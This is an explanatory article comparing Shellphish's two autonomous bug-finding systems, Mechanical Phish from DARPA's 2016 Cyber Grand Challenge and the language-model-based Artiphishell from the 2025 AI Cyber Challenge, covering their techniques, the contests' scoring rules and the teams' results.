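# Shellphish from the Cyber Grand Challenge to AIxCC, and the debate over autonomous hacking

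## Shellphish and the two contests for autonomous hacking systems

Shellphish is a team of university hackers that grew out of a computer security lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). It built a system for each of the two contests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run for machines that find and fix software flaws without human help. Mechanical Phish came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), which ran from 2014 to 2016, and Artiphishell came fifth in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached each final, and Shellphish is the only name on both of DARPA's lists of finalists (DARPA, 2016; DARPA, 2024). Artiphishell relies on large language models, which did not exist when Mechanical Phish was built, so comparing the two systems shows how one group worked on much the same problem with two generations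 of tools.

### Flaws, exploits and the machines that look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the software or secret data. A patch is a change that removes the flaw without breaking what the software is supposed to do. Suppose a program sets aside room for a hundred characters of a user's name and never checks the length. A name of two hundred characters then overwrites whatever the program keeps next in memory, and the program usually crashes. But a carefully built name can make the program run the attacker's instructions, and that name is an exploit. The patch may be a single line that checks the length.

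Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It works on fairly large programs, but random alteration will almost never produce a password or checksum needed to reach part of the code. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. It can work out the password, but it slows down on large programs because the number of possible paths multiplies at every branch. Static analysis examines code without running it. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that it was of little use for the CGC because it produces no input that triggers the flaw. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, including program code, to predict how a text continues. It can read code, suggest where the flaws are and draft a repair, but a person or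 another program has to check the answer.

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) use the term "cyber reasoning system" for a program that can reason about new flaws, prove that they exist and devise defences such as patches, with no human involved while it runs. It differs from a scanner, which only flags suspect code and raises many false alarms. The AIxCC finalist Theori used a scanner to produce thousands of candidate bugs and then used language models to pick out the real ones, according to *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison that Trail of Bits, a rival finalist, drew up from interviews.

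A cyber reasoning system also differs from a tool that assists a human analyst, such as a fuzzer used on its own. With a fuzzer, a person chooses what to test, analyzes the crash and writes the patch.

Cyber reasoning systems are harder to distinguish from general AI agents. A general agent is a language model with access to tools, and users can give it many kinds of task, including hacking. A cyber reasoning system does one job. Its designers usually fix much of the order of work in advance, and any language model is usually one component among many. But Trail of Bits estimated that the team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain got about 90% of its proofs by direct AI reasoning and kept conventional fuzzing as a fallback. A system like that differs from a general agent mostly in being set up for one job.

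In these contests, autonomy means only that nobody intervenes during the run. At both CGC events, DARPA barred humans from helping with any of the reasoning, from reverse engineering to writing patches. Team members could still restart a crashed system at the 2015 qualifier. At the 2016 final they could only watch from couches on the far side of an air gap, and DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* did not require them to attend. For AIxCC, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the agency revoked each team's access to its cloud account when the round opened and limited the systems' internet access to the contest's interface, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the software.

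People did all the work before that moment, including designing the systems. The AIxCC finalists also had three unscored rehearsals between April and June 2025, after which they could study the records and fix what had broken. DARPA chose the programs and supplied the entry points into them. A system that does well under these conditions can do the work unaided, but it has never had to choose a target.

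### From a student team to a network of laboratories

Giovanni Vigna, a professor at UCSB, founded Shellphish in 2005 so that he and his graduate students could compete in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. Each team in the contest defends a networked computer, and all the computers run the same services, so a team that finds a flaw in its own machine must patch it and can exploit it on the others. A team that breaks into another computer retrieves a secret string, the flag, and submits it to the organisers as evidence. Shellphish's members, who call themselves "hackademics", turned ideas from the games into research papers and tools, and used the tools in later games.

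The CGC removed the human players from this game. It suited the laboratory well, but when DARPA invited proposals for funded teams, the laboratory was too busy to apply. A group of students later entered through the track open to anyone. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that they left the work until about two and a half weeks before the qualifier. By the team's own account, the prototype "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash" (binaries are compiled programs). It still crashed 42 of roughly 130 programs and protected 49, which earned the team a place in the final and $750,000 to build a proper system. The group then put the work off again. A dozen people, none of whom had built a cyber reasoning system before, did most of it in the last three months, with about three person-years of effort.

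Over the next decade the students scattered, and several became professors. Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang, who both worked on Mechanical Phish, now teach at Arizona State University. ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) reported that they and their colleague Adam Doupé had organised a small company there to support the team. The AIxCC team had 25 members at the semifinal, from Arizona State, UCSB and Purdue University. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) described a wider collective of hundreds of people, guided by Vigna and Christopher Kruegel. Shellphish in 2025 was thus a larger and partly different group from the dozen people of 2016, so any comparison of the two systems also compares different teams.

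### The two finals side by side

The CGC final took place on 4 August 2016 and consisted of 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. DARPA's pages give different lengths for it, from eight hours to nearly twelve, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say ten. Up to 30 programs were in play at once, and every team began with identical copies. In each round, a machine could send the organisers patches for its own copies and exploits to run against its rivals' copies. But patching a program took it out of service for a round, and opponents could download the patched version and look for holes in it.

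AIxCC dropped the head-to-head format of the Cyber Grand Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by competitors and organisers, describes a final of about 143 hours in which each system worked through 53 software projects, 48 of them scored. In a third of the scored projects, the system had to search the whole code base. In the rest, it received a proposed code change and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Some projects came with a scanner's report, and the system had to judge whether the report was right.

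| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | More than 100 teams | 42 teams |
| Finalists | 7 | 7 |
| Targets | Compiled programs written for the contest | Modified versions of real open-source projects in C and Java |
| Operating environment | DECREE, with seven system calls | Ordinary Linux builds with supplied test entry points |
| Flaws | Built into custom software | 63 known flaws, mostly planted; newly found real ones also counted |
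| Required proof | A working exploit | An input that reliably triggers a crash |
| Final | 95 rounds, about 10 hours | About 143 hours |
| Resources per team | 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores | $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit |
| Prize for reaching the final | $750,000 for teams without DARPA funding | $2 million |
| Prizes in the final | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |

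AIxCC probably had a larger field in practice than the CGC, although the CGC's initial entry figure is higher. DARPA's *CGC* page counts over 100 teams at the start, but only 28 took part in the qualifier, according to *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) by LegitBS, the group that ran DEF CON's own contest at the time. DARPA received nearly 40 systems for the AIxCC semifinal.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each provided $50,000 per team, for a total of $150,000, three times the language-model budget in the table. That money supported development for the final, whereas Zhang and colleagues give the allowance for the run itself, so the two amounts most likely cover different spending.

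DARPA's prize announcements match its rules in both contests. The AIxCC total of $29.5 million in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) consists of $7 million for small businesses at the outset, $14 million for the seven finalists and $8.5 million for the top three. Shellphish won $1.5 million in the CGC, half for qualifying and half for third place. It received $3 million from AIxCC before the final, with an initial $1 million in March 2024 and $2 million at the semifinal, but won no prize for finishing fifth in the final.

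### What the change of format made easier and harder

Compiled programs are hard to read because the compiler has turned the source code into machine instructions and discarded most of the names and comments that explained it. An analysis tool must reconstruct the program's structure, and a patching tool must fit new instructions into the old ones without breaking or slowing the program. DARPA offset this difficulty by writing an extremely simple operating system for the CGC, called DECREE. It had no files and only seven system calls, which are requests that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to send data or obtain memory. Linux has more than 300, and symbolic execution needs a model of what each one does. Many in Team Shellphish thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day.

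AIxCC reversed this trade, giving the systems source code but requiring them to work on real software. Language models have learned from source code, and a patch to it is a few edited lines that a maintainer can read. DARPA also supplied tools to build and test each project, along with harnesses, small programs that feed an input into a chosen part of the software, so the systems did not have to work out how to reach the code. However, the projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, and a single build could take eight minutes, a delay that a system may face again whenever it tests a new repair. The compiled harnesses for Wireshark, a network analyser, needed about a terabyte of disk. The flaws also varied more. Some let an attacker insert a command into the input or reach files outside the permitted folder, and such flaws do not necessarily crash a program the way corrupted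 memory does.

Language models created a problem that the CGC did not have, because a model might recall a famous flaw from its training data instead of finding it. The organisers therefore wrote most of the AIxCC flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration. DARPA also forbade systems from comparing the contest's copy of public software with the public version, since the differences could reveal the planted flaws.

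The move from attacking rivals to repairing code matters most because it changes what the results can show about hacking. In the CGC final, a crash earned no points until the machine turned it into an exploit that worked on a rival's copy of the program, which the rival might already have patched. AIxCC required only an input that crashed the program through a harness, so a system could win without taking control of a program. Mechanical Phish's record is therefore direct evidence about automated attack, while Artiphishell's is evidence about the search for flaws that precedes an attack.

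The rules for patches also became stricter. In the CGC final, a patch could leave a flaw in place as long as no opponent exploited it, which rewarded general hardening of a program. AIxCC required a patch to remove the flaw itself. DARPA checked each patch against the project's functional tests and against proofs from DARPA and all the teams, and it ruled out patches that only hid the symptom. Its example was a program that releases the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash but ruin the software. A successful patch could score three times as much as a proof.

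Strategy was simpler in AIxCC than in the CGC. A CGC machine had to weigh the downtime of a patch against the chance of an attack while its opponents adapted. AIxCC teams worked separately on the same projects, though one team's proof of a vulnerability could still expose another's incomplete patch. The harder decisions were about money. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) puts the budget at about $100 per challenge in the semifinal and $1,000 or more in the final. DARPA disregarded anything a system submitted after it had overspent. CGC servers cost a team the same whether they were busy or idle, but an AIxCC system had to decide for six days, without human correction, which questions were worth paying a language model to answer.

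The contests also differed in how they handled the release of competitors' software. DARPA claimed no rights to the software of the CGC's self-funded entrants. Shellphish published Mechanical Phish anyway, and as of early 2017 it was the only team to have released its whole system. For AIxCC, DARPA made publication a condition of competing in the final, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the code of all seven finalists, including Artiphishell.

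## Mechanical Phish: fuzzing and symbolic execution in 2016

Mechanical Phish consisted of separate programs that passed work to one another through a shared database. Driller looked for inputs that crashed a target. Rex and two smaller tools tried to turn the crashes into exploits, and Patcherex rewrote the target to make it harder to attack. Most of this relied on angr, a framework for analysing compiled programs that the Santa Barbara laboratory published shortly after it qualified for the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues reported that the system had about 100,000 lines of code, about 70,000 of them in angr.

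### How Driller found crashes

Driller builds on AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free fuzzer that every CGC finalist used. AFL runs the target on an input and records each step from one block of code to the next. If an input produces a step that no earlier input produced, AFL keeps that input and alters it further. This lets AFL gradually reach deeper into a program without a description of the input the program expects.

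The method works poorly when a program requires one exact value. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen et al., 2016) gives the example of a program that reads a 32-bit number and calls a faulty function only if the number equals 0x0123ABCD. A random guess is right once in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) tries, which takes around fifty days on average at a thousand tries a second. AFL's records don't help, because every wrong number takes the same path through the program, however close it is to the right one. Symbolic execution finds the number at once, because it only has to solve x = 0x0123ABCD at the branch.

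Symbolic execution fails on its own because the number of paths multiplies with each branch, a problem known as path explosion. Another program in the paper reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and reaches its fault only if the count is exactly 25. Each comparison can go two ways, so there are 2^100 paths to follow, or about 10^30. AFL works better here because it evaluates an input by roughly how often the comparison succeeded, regardless of where the Bs are.

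Driller alternates between the two techniques:

1. AFL explores until a set number of alterations, proportional to the length of the input, has produced no new step. Driller then treats it as stuck.
2. angr retraces only the inputs that AFL found interesting. It fixes every byte to the value it had in AFL's run, so each branch can go only one way and there is one path to follow.
3. At each branch, Driller checks whether the direction not taken would produce a step that no input has produced so far. If it would, Driller releases the fixed bytes, keeps the conditions that the path itself imposes, and has a solver compute an input that goes the other way.
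4. AFL takes the new input and carries on altering it from the far side of the check.

One program from the CGC qualifier, which models electrical circuits, needed this loop three times. AFL got stuck after 58 blocks of code, at a check for either of two exact numbers that select a mode of operation. The solver supplied both. AFL soon stalled again, and a second round of solving let it reach 271 more blocks. The third round produced the codes for particular circuit components, including breakers, and AFL then triggered a bug in the program's handling of breakers. Finding the crash took about two and a quarter hours, and neither technique found it on its own.

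### How much the combination added

Stephens and colleagues compared the three approaches on 126 programs from the qualifier, with up to 24 hours for each program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 of them, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77.

Fuzzing therefore accounted for most of the results, and the solver helped less often than the examples might suggest. AFL got stuck on 41 programs. The solver found new inputs for 13 of these, and nine of the 13 then crashed. Symbolic execution alone had already crashed three of the nine, leaving six that only the combination could crash. In the 13 programs where the solver helped, though, its inputs let AFL reach much more code. AFL's first run accounted for 28% of all the steps eventually found, the solver's inputs for 15%, and the fuzzing that followed for 57%.

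The winner of the qualifier also crashed 77 programs, while Shellphish's own prototype crashed 42 during the qualifier. Stephens and colleagues call the comparison with the winner only indicative, because they had extra time and could refine Driller as they went. The test programs were also artificial, as AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, pointed out in the mailing-list thread that Eißfeldt (2016) started with *'Driller' tool uses AFL*. He thought the approach was viable but wrote that finding new bugs in real, heavily fuzzed code would be stronger validation.

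A rival's results offer some support. ForAllSecure, the Pittsburgh company behind the winning system, Mayhem, also combined the two techniques. Its co-founder Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Often the fuzzer found a bug only after symbolic execution had guided it to the right part of the program.

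Driller's division of labour does not work for some programs. If a program accepts a command only together with a matching hash, a short value computed from the command, almost any change AFL makes will break the match, so AFL is useless beyond that check. Driller must then rely on symbolic execution alone, which brings back the problem of path explosion.

### From crashes to exploits

Two kinds of exploit counted in the final. A machine could either show control of the target's processor by setting two registers to values agreed with the organisers, or read four bytes of secret data from the target's memory.

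Rex, the main exploitation tool, retraced a crashing input with angr to get formulas that described the program's state at the crash in terms of the input. For each technique on a fixed list of standard ones, Rex then used a solver to check whether any input would make it work. Rex did not have to identify the programmer's mistake, since many different mistakes lead to the same kind of crash.

PovFuzzer was cruder than Rex. It changed the crashing input one byte at a time and recorded which bytes affected the registers. It could not handle complicated cases, but it was much faster and did not depend on angr, which Team Shellphish admit "might still have occasional bugs". Colorguard covered flaws that leak the secret data without a crash. It treated only that data as unknown and checked whether anyone could work out part of it from the program's output.

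Shoshitaishvili and colleagues think this "bag of techniques" limited what the system could exploit. Human attackers often bring a program into a favourable state before they trigger the flaw. Rex could not go back and do that, so it depended on AFL happening to find a crash with the program already in such a state.

### Patches that ignored the flaw

Patcherex added the same general protections to every program, without using anything Driller had learned about the program's flaws. One protection used a random number chosen at startup to scramble the return addresses in a program's memory, so that an attacker who overwrote an address could not predict where the program would go next. Another stopped the program from sending out four consecutive bytes of the secret data. The team had also planned targeted repairs, but it lacked the people to finish them and worried about replacing the same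 program too many times. According to Brumley, Mayhem both hardened the whole program and added safety checks where it had found a bug.

Protections slow a program down, and teams lost points if a patch added more than 5% to running time or memory use. Most of the contest's programs were compiled without the usual optimisations. Patcherex applied some of these, and the time saved often offset the slowdown from the protections.

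Some of the code Patcherex added had nothing to do with security. It included code that froze QEMU, an emulator that rivals were likely to use for analysis, and this also broke DARPA's live visualisation of the final. Patcherex also added a back door so that Mechanical Phish could break into any rival that copied its patches. Both additions made sense in a game where opponents could download each other's patches, but no maintainer would want them in real software.

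### What a patch cost

For each program in each round, a team's score was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much a patch had slowed it. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the team's exploit hit, so an exploit that worked on two of them gave 1.33.

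A team that did not patch a program or attack anyone therefore earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 points if nobody exploited the program, and 100 if somebody did. A team that patched a program scored zero for it during the round of downtime that followed.

Suppose a program is in play for n rounds and rivals would exploit it in k of them. Unpatched, it earns 200n − 100k points. With a perfect patch applied at the start, it earns 200(n − 1), which is more only if k is greater than 2. If an imperfect patch lowers availability to 0.9, the program earns 180 points in each later round. Over 11 rounds that makes 1,800 points, against 2,200 − 100k without the patch, so k must be greater than 4 for the patch to earn more.

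Whether to patch thus depended on how many programs the machines would exploit. Shellphish guessed about 70%, the proportion that had crashed in the qualifier, and its own exploits had worked on a similar share of DARPA's practice programs, so it set Mechanical Phish to patch every program once. The seven finalists together exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, according to the follow-up study *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017).

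### Third place, and how it might have been first

| Team and system | Points | Programs exploited | Flags captured | Own programs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure, Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| TECHx, Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Shellphish, Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| DeepRed, Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| CodeJitsu, Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
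| CSDS, Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Disekt, Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own compromised, but came third. Its lead in attack was partly due to Mayhem's bad luck. Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. By then it had exploited ten programs to Mechanical Phish's six, although Mechanical Phish had captured slightly more flags.

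Mechanical Phish lost the points through its patches. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests, the failure rate had been under 2%. A timing fault also made the system submit some patches more than once, for a total of 107 submissions. Team Shellphish calculate that the system lost about 17,000 points to downtime after submissions alone, or roughly 160 per submission, close to the 200 in the example above.

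The team then recalculated its score under other strategies:

- If Mechanical Phish had patched a program only after launching its own exploit against it, it would have scored 271,506 and won by about 1,500 points.
- If it had attacked but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second.
- An entrant that connected and did nothing at all would have scored 255,678, enough for third place.

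A independent analysis supports the last result. In the blog post *the only winning move* (2016), fuzyll, who had a small part in another entrant's early work, used DARPA's round-by-round data to calculate that an idle machine would have scored 258,500 and also placed third. The figures probably differ because fuzyll counted a program as exploited only in rounds when an attack succeeded, whereas Shellphish assumed that attacks continued in every round after the first success. Mayhem, which won the contest, came close to testing this in practice, since its score in fuzyll's table is identical to the idle machine's from round 71 to round 94.

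Recalculations like these depend on the other teams behaving the same way, and every team could have scored more with some different choice. Mayhem would presumably have won easily if it had stayed online. But the idle machine's score weakens the larger claims made for the final. In a DARPA (2016) statement released afterwards, Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called it proof of principle that "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". The machines did find, exploit and patch flaws without help. Most of them, though, lost more points through defence than they saved, and the best total was less than half of the 568,800 that fuzyll calculates for perfect play.

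The order of the middle places may not mean much either. DARPA had trouble measuring performance consistently, and teams got different availability scores for identical, unpatched programs. Shellphish had the lowest average, 0.982, and the highest was 0.999. Swapping those two averages would have shifted the teams' relative scores by about 3.2%, more than the 2.9% gap between second and third place. Measurements of one program also affected others. After Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the scores of all its other patched programs fell sharply, and it withdrew every patch. In fuzyll's table, it scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in the next three rounds, when an idle machine would have earned 2,900 in each.

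### A prototype built for a toy system

Shellphish caused some of the trouble itself. A stray line of code stopped the system from exploiting any target made up of several programs working together. Another fault made the system download all the recorded network traffic every minute. This overloaded it, so it analysed traffic for only the first 15 rounds. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for 15. The team traced part of the shortfall to the stray line and blamed the rest on scheduling faults it had not managed to identify.

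More time would have fixed these bugs, but the dependence on DECREE, the contest's simplified operating system, was a more fundamental limitation. Team Shellphish call Mechanical Phish "a glorified research prototype" and note that it could handle Linux programs only if they kept to a very limited set of system calls. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also doubted that Patcherex's preferred method, which converts a compiled program back into editable assembly code and rebuilds it, would give satisfactory results on large programs, where it is harder to tell code from data.

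### Working with people, and against them

Shellphish had also qualified for that year's human contest at DEF CON, which followed the CGC format so that the winning machine could take part. The team ran Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. The system used the players' inputs to each program as starting points for its fuzzer. By the team's account, Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities in this way, including some it could not have reached without the human inputs. The team finished tenth of 15.

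*Rise of the HaCRS* tested this by extending Mechanical Phish to send small tasks to people with no hacking experience, many of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. The people used the programs and supplied inputs, and the machine did everything else. With their help, the number of bugs found in 85 programs rose from 36 to 56. The machine alone could not work out what a program was for. Several contest programs, for example, were text-based games, in which a person could read the instructions and play to a stage that randomly altered inputs would rarely reach.

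Mayhem played at DEF CON without human help and came last. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, PPP (LegitBS, 2016). LegitBS noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. The narrow gap between Mayhem and the team above it is weak evidence of near-parity if the scoring, like the CGC's, rewarded teams for doing nothing. But the result may understate Mayhem's ability. In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, its builders mention technical problems and say the contest had perhaps a dozen hard programs, while the CGC had something like a hundred easier ones.

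Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, credits people with abstraction, intuition and the ability to invent new kinds of attack, and machines with precision and scale. PPP's players once suspected a particular line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, because they would have had to track an extremely complicated program state. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

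## Artiphishell: fuzzing and language models in 2025

Artiphishell kept the fuzzer from 2016, updated as AFL++, but used language models for much of the work that Mechanical Phish had done with a solver. It had 53 components, and the team wrote its own platform to start them on demand and pass results between them. Zhang and colleagues studied the code that all seven finalists submitted and found that Artiphishell covered a wider range of techniques than any other system.

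The contest's logs are too incomplete to show which component found which flaw, but an invented example can show how the components work together. Suppose a proposed change to a C library that reads PDF files removes a length check from the code for embedded forms, so that an overlong field overwrites memory. The library reaches that code only if the file is a valid PDF and the form decompresses correctly.

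### From a code change to a crash

The fuzzer starts from sample files that the team collected before the contest. Artiphishell matches them to a harness by name, or by the input format that a language model infers from the harness's code. A model also writes short Python scripts that generate more files.

Random changes to a PDF mostly break its structure, so the library rejects the file before it reads any form. A component called Grammar Guy addresses this by having a language model write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid files, and revise it based on how much of the program the files reach. Trail of Bits reported that this also helped with database queries, web addresses and binary protocols, and that it used a sizable part of the system's language-model budget.

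Models also write hints for the fuzzer, which no other finalist tried. The hints use a technique called IJON, in which an extra line in the program exposes an internal value to the fuzzer. The fuzzer then treats a change in that value as progress, just as it treats reaching new code. In the PDF library, a model might mark the length of the form field, so that the fuzzer keeps any file that makes the field longer.

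A second search starts from the code. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, flag suspicious patterns, and a language model also examines the code for possible flaws. Artiphishell combines these results as weighted votes and ranks the suspected flaws. Because the task is to check a proposed change, it concentrates on the changed lines and related code. Static analysis was of little use to the team in the CGC, but Artiphishell can act on the warnings by having agents try to trigger the suspected flaws.

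The first agent tries to write a script whose output reaches the suspect line. It can consult the chain of function calls that leads there, run the program in a debugger and see how far each attempt got. The second agent starts from a file that reaches the line and tries to make the program crash. If the fuzzer has reached the line without a crash, Artiphishell passes its file to the second agent. It also gives the agents' failed attempts to the fuzzer to alter further. Once a file crashes the library, Artiphishell checks that the crash is not a duplicate and submits the proof immediately.

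### What replaced the solver

Zhang and colleagues report that Team Atlanta's Atlantis was the only finalist that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. If so, Artiphishell was a striking change for Shellphish, whose members wrote the symbolic execution framework angr. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research Artiphishell builds on, presents the system as a demonstration of its "AI stack", which is consistent with the finding but too general to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues had Shellphish's internal white paper and spoke to team members, but they counted only functions that were switched on in the submitted version, so Shellphish may have built a symbolic component and left it out.

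Several techniques together did what the solver had done before. To match exact values, like the 32-bit number that stopped AFL in 2016, Artiphishell extracted likely values from the program and gave them to the fuzzer as a dictionary. Grammars handled the structure of inputs, and language models could work out what an input had to look like after the program had transformed it. The finalists' systems found flaws behind URL encoding, Unicode normalisation and zlib compression, all of which make a fuzzer's usual feedback ineffective.

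Models were less dependable when a calculation had many exact steps. Every system missed two flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that required the input to pass through a series of cryptographic transformations. One used XOR and bit shifts, and the other used AES encryption with Base64 encoding. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that build up when a model does the whole calculation itself, and suggest having a tool check the steps. Atlantis missed both flaws even though it included symbolic execution.

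### Two patchers and an hour's wait

The obvious repair for the PDF library is to restore the length check. A careless repair might skip embedded forms, which would stop the crash but break the feature.

Artiphishell first looks for the cause of the crash, using both a language-model agent and a conventional component that ranks likely locations using warnings from static analysis, the function calls active at the crash and statistics from the fuzzer. Two kinds of patcher then propose repairs. One is a group of agents that can search the code, write a patch and criticise it. The other uses program analysis to select the relevant code and asks a model for a patch in a single attempt.

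Each patch has to compile, stop up to 20 different proofs of the flaw and pass the project's own tests. Artiphishell uses a model to check whether the patch fixes the cause or only hides the symptom, then fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to see whether the flaw can be triggered another way.

Even then, Artiphishell waits at least an hour before submitting. Several crashes may have the same cause, so it recalculates the smallest set of patches that covers all its proofs whenever a new one arrives. The delay gives it time to find out whether one patch makes another unnecessary.

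### How AIxCC scored the work

AIxCC (2025) set out the final rules in the June version of its scoring guide. For each challenge, a team's score was

score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles).

A proof was worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct judgement of a scanner's report 1. Each value fell steadily to half over the time allowed:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time).

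A bundle linked findings about the same flaw. Linking a proof to its patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and correctly adding a scanner's report raised the bundle's maximum from 4 points to 7. A bundle with a wrong link lost as many points as it would have gained if correct.

If Artiphishell proves the PDF flaw a quarter of the way through the allotted time, the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. A patch at the halfway mark earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and the bundle adds 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

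The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. DARPA's first version of the rules, from March 2025, had used a square instead of a fourth power. The change made mistakes much cheaper:

| Share of submissions correct | Points kept, March rule | Points kept, June rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 75% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
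| 40% | 64% | 87.0% |
| 25% | 43.8% | 68.4% |

Artiphishell submitted proofs at once and held patches back, which fits a scoring rule that counted redundant patches, but not redundant proofs, as errors. Under the June rule, however, waiting may have lost more points than it saved. If the team had 24 hours for the PDF challenge, an hour's delay would reduce the combined score for the patch and its bundle by about 0.19 points. Submitting one wrong patch alongside the three correct submissions would lose about 0.04 points, compared with 0.59 under the March rule.

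### Fifth place with most of the model budget unspent

| Team and system | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Bundles | Total | Points lost to errors | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 | $21,100 |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 | $11,500 |
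| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 | $600 |

The points in each category include the accuracy multiplier. Artiphishell was the most accurate of the systems. Of its 31 proofs, excluding duplicates, 90.3% were correct, as were all 11 of its patches and all seven of its bundles. It judged nine of the 13 scanner reports correctly. AIxCC gave the team an award for a patch success rate above 95%.

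Patches and bundles accounted for nearly 90% of the score gap between Artiphishell and Atlantis. Artiphishell had 28 correct proofs but only 11 patches, while Atlantis had 31 correct patches. Artiphishell's patches were also slower. They earned 4.9 points each on average, compared with 5.5 for Atlantis. Under the time formula, those averages correspond to submitting about a third and a sixth of the way through the time allowed, respectively.

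Theori took the opposite approach. Only about 20 of its 63 patches were correct, yet it earned almost twice as many patch points as Shellphish. Still, without its errors it would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits. Looser filters might have helped Shellphish, but Artiphishell probably didn't have many more good patches to submit.

The system spent $2,900 of its $50,000 in language-model credit and $54,900 of its $85,000 cloud-computing budget. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shellphish reported in an August 2025 post-mortem that it had misconfigured the language-model budget. They also mention reliability problems that kept many of the system's techniques from earning points. The team had used language models heavily during development, processing more than 10 billion tokens (word fragments), according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*.

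Artiphishell's results fit a system that made too little use of its language models. In C, where ordinary fuzzing works well, it earned slightly more for proofs than Buttercup did. In Java, where fuzzing works badly, only Lacrosse earned less. BugBuster came second in proofs while spending even less on models, which suggests that limited model use hurt Artiphishell's patching more than its search for flaws. BugBuster's own low patch score had a separate cause, a bug in the component that submitted patches.

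It is hard to say how much a correct budget would have helped Artiphishell. Trail of Bits (2025) called language models "money well-spent", noting that the top two teams had spent the most on them. But a system that keeps running has more time both to spend money and to score. Theori also came within nine points of Trail of Bits while spending about half as much on models, and FuzzingBrain outspent Theori but finished well behind it.

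### What the scores measured

Reliability decided much of the ranking. The final had seven phases, and Buttercup stopped working after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. A fault kept Atlantis from working on one set of Java challenges, but it scored in every phase. Team Atlanta felt more relief than excitement at winning, and wrote that it had only hoped its system would run as intended.

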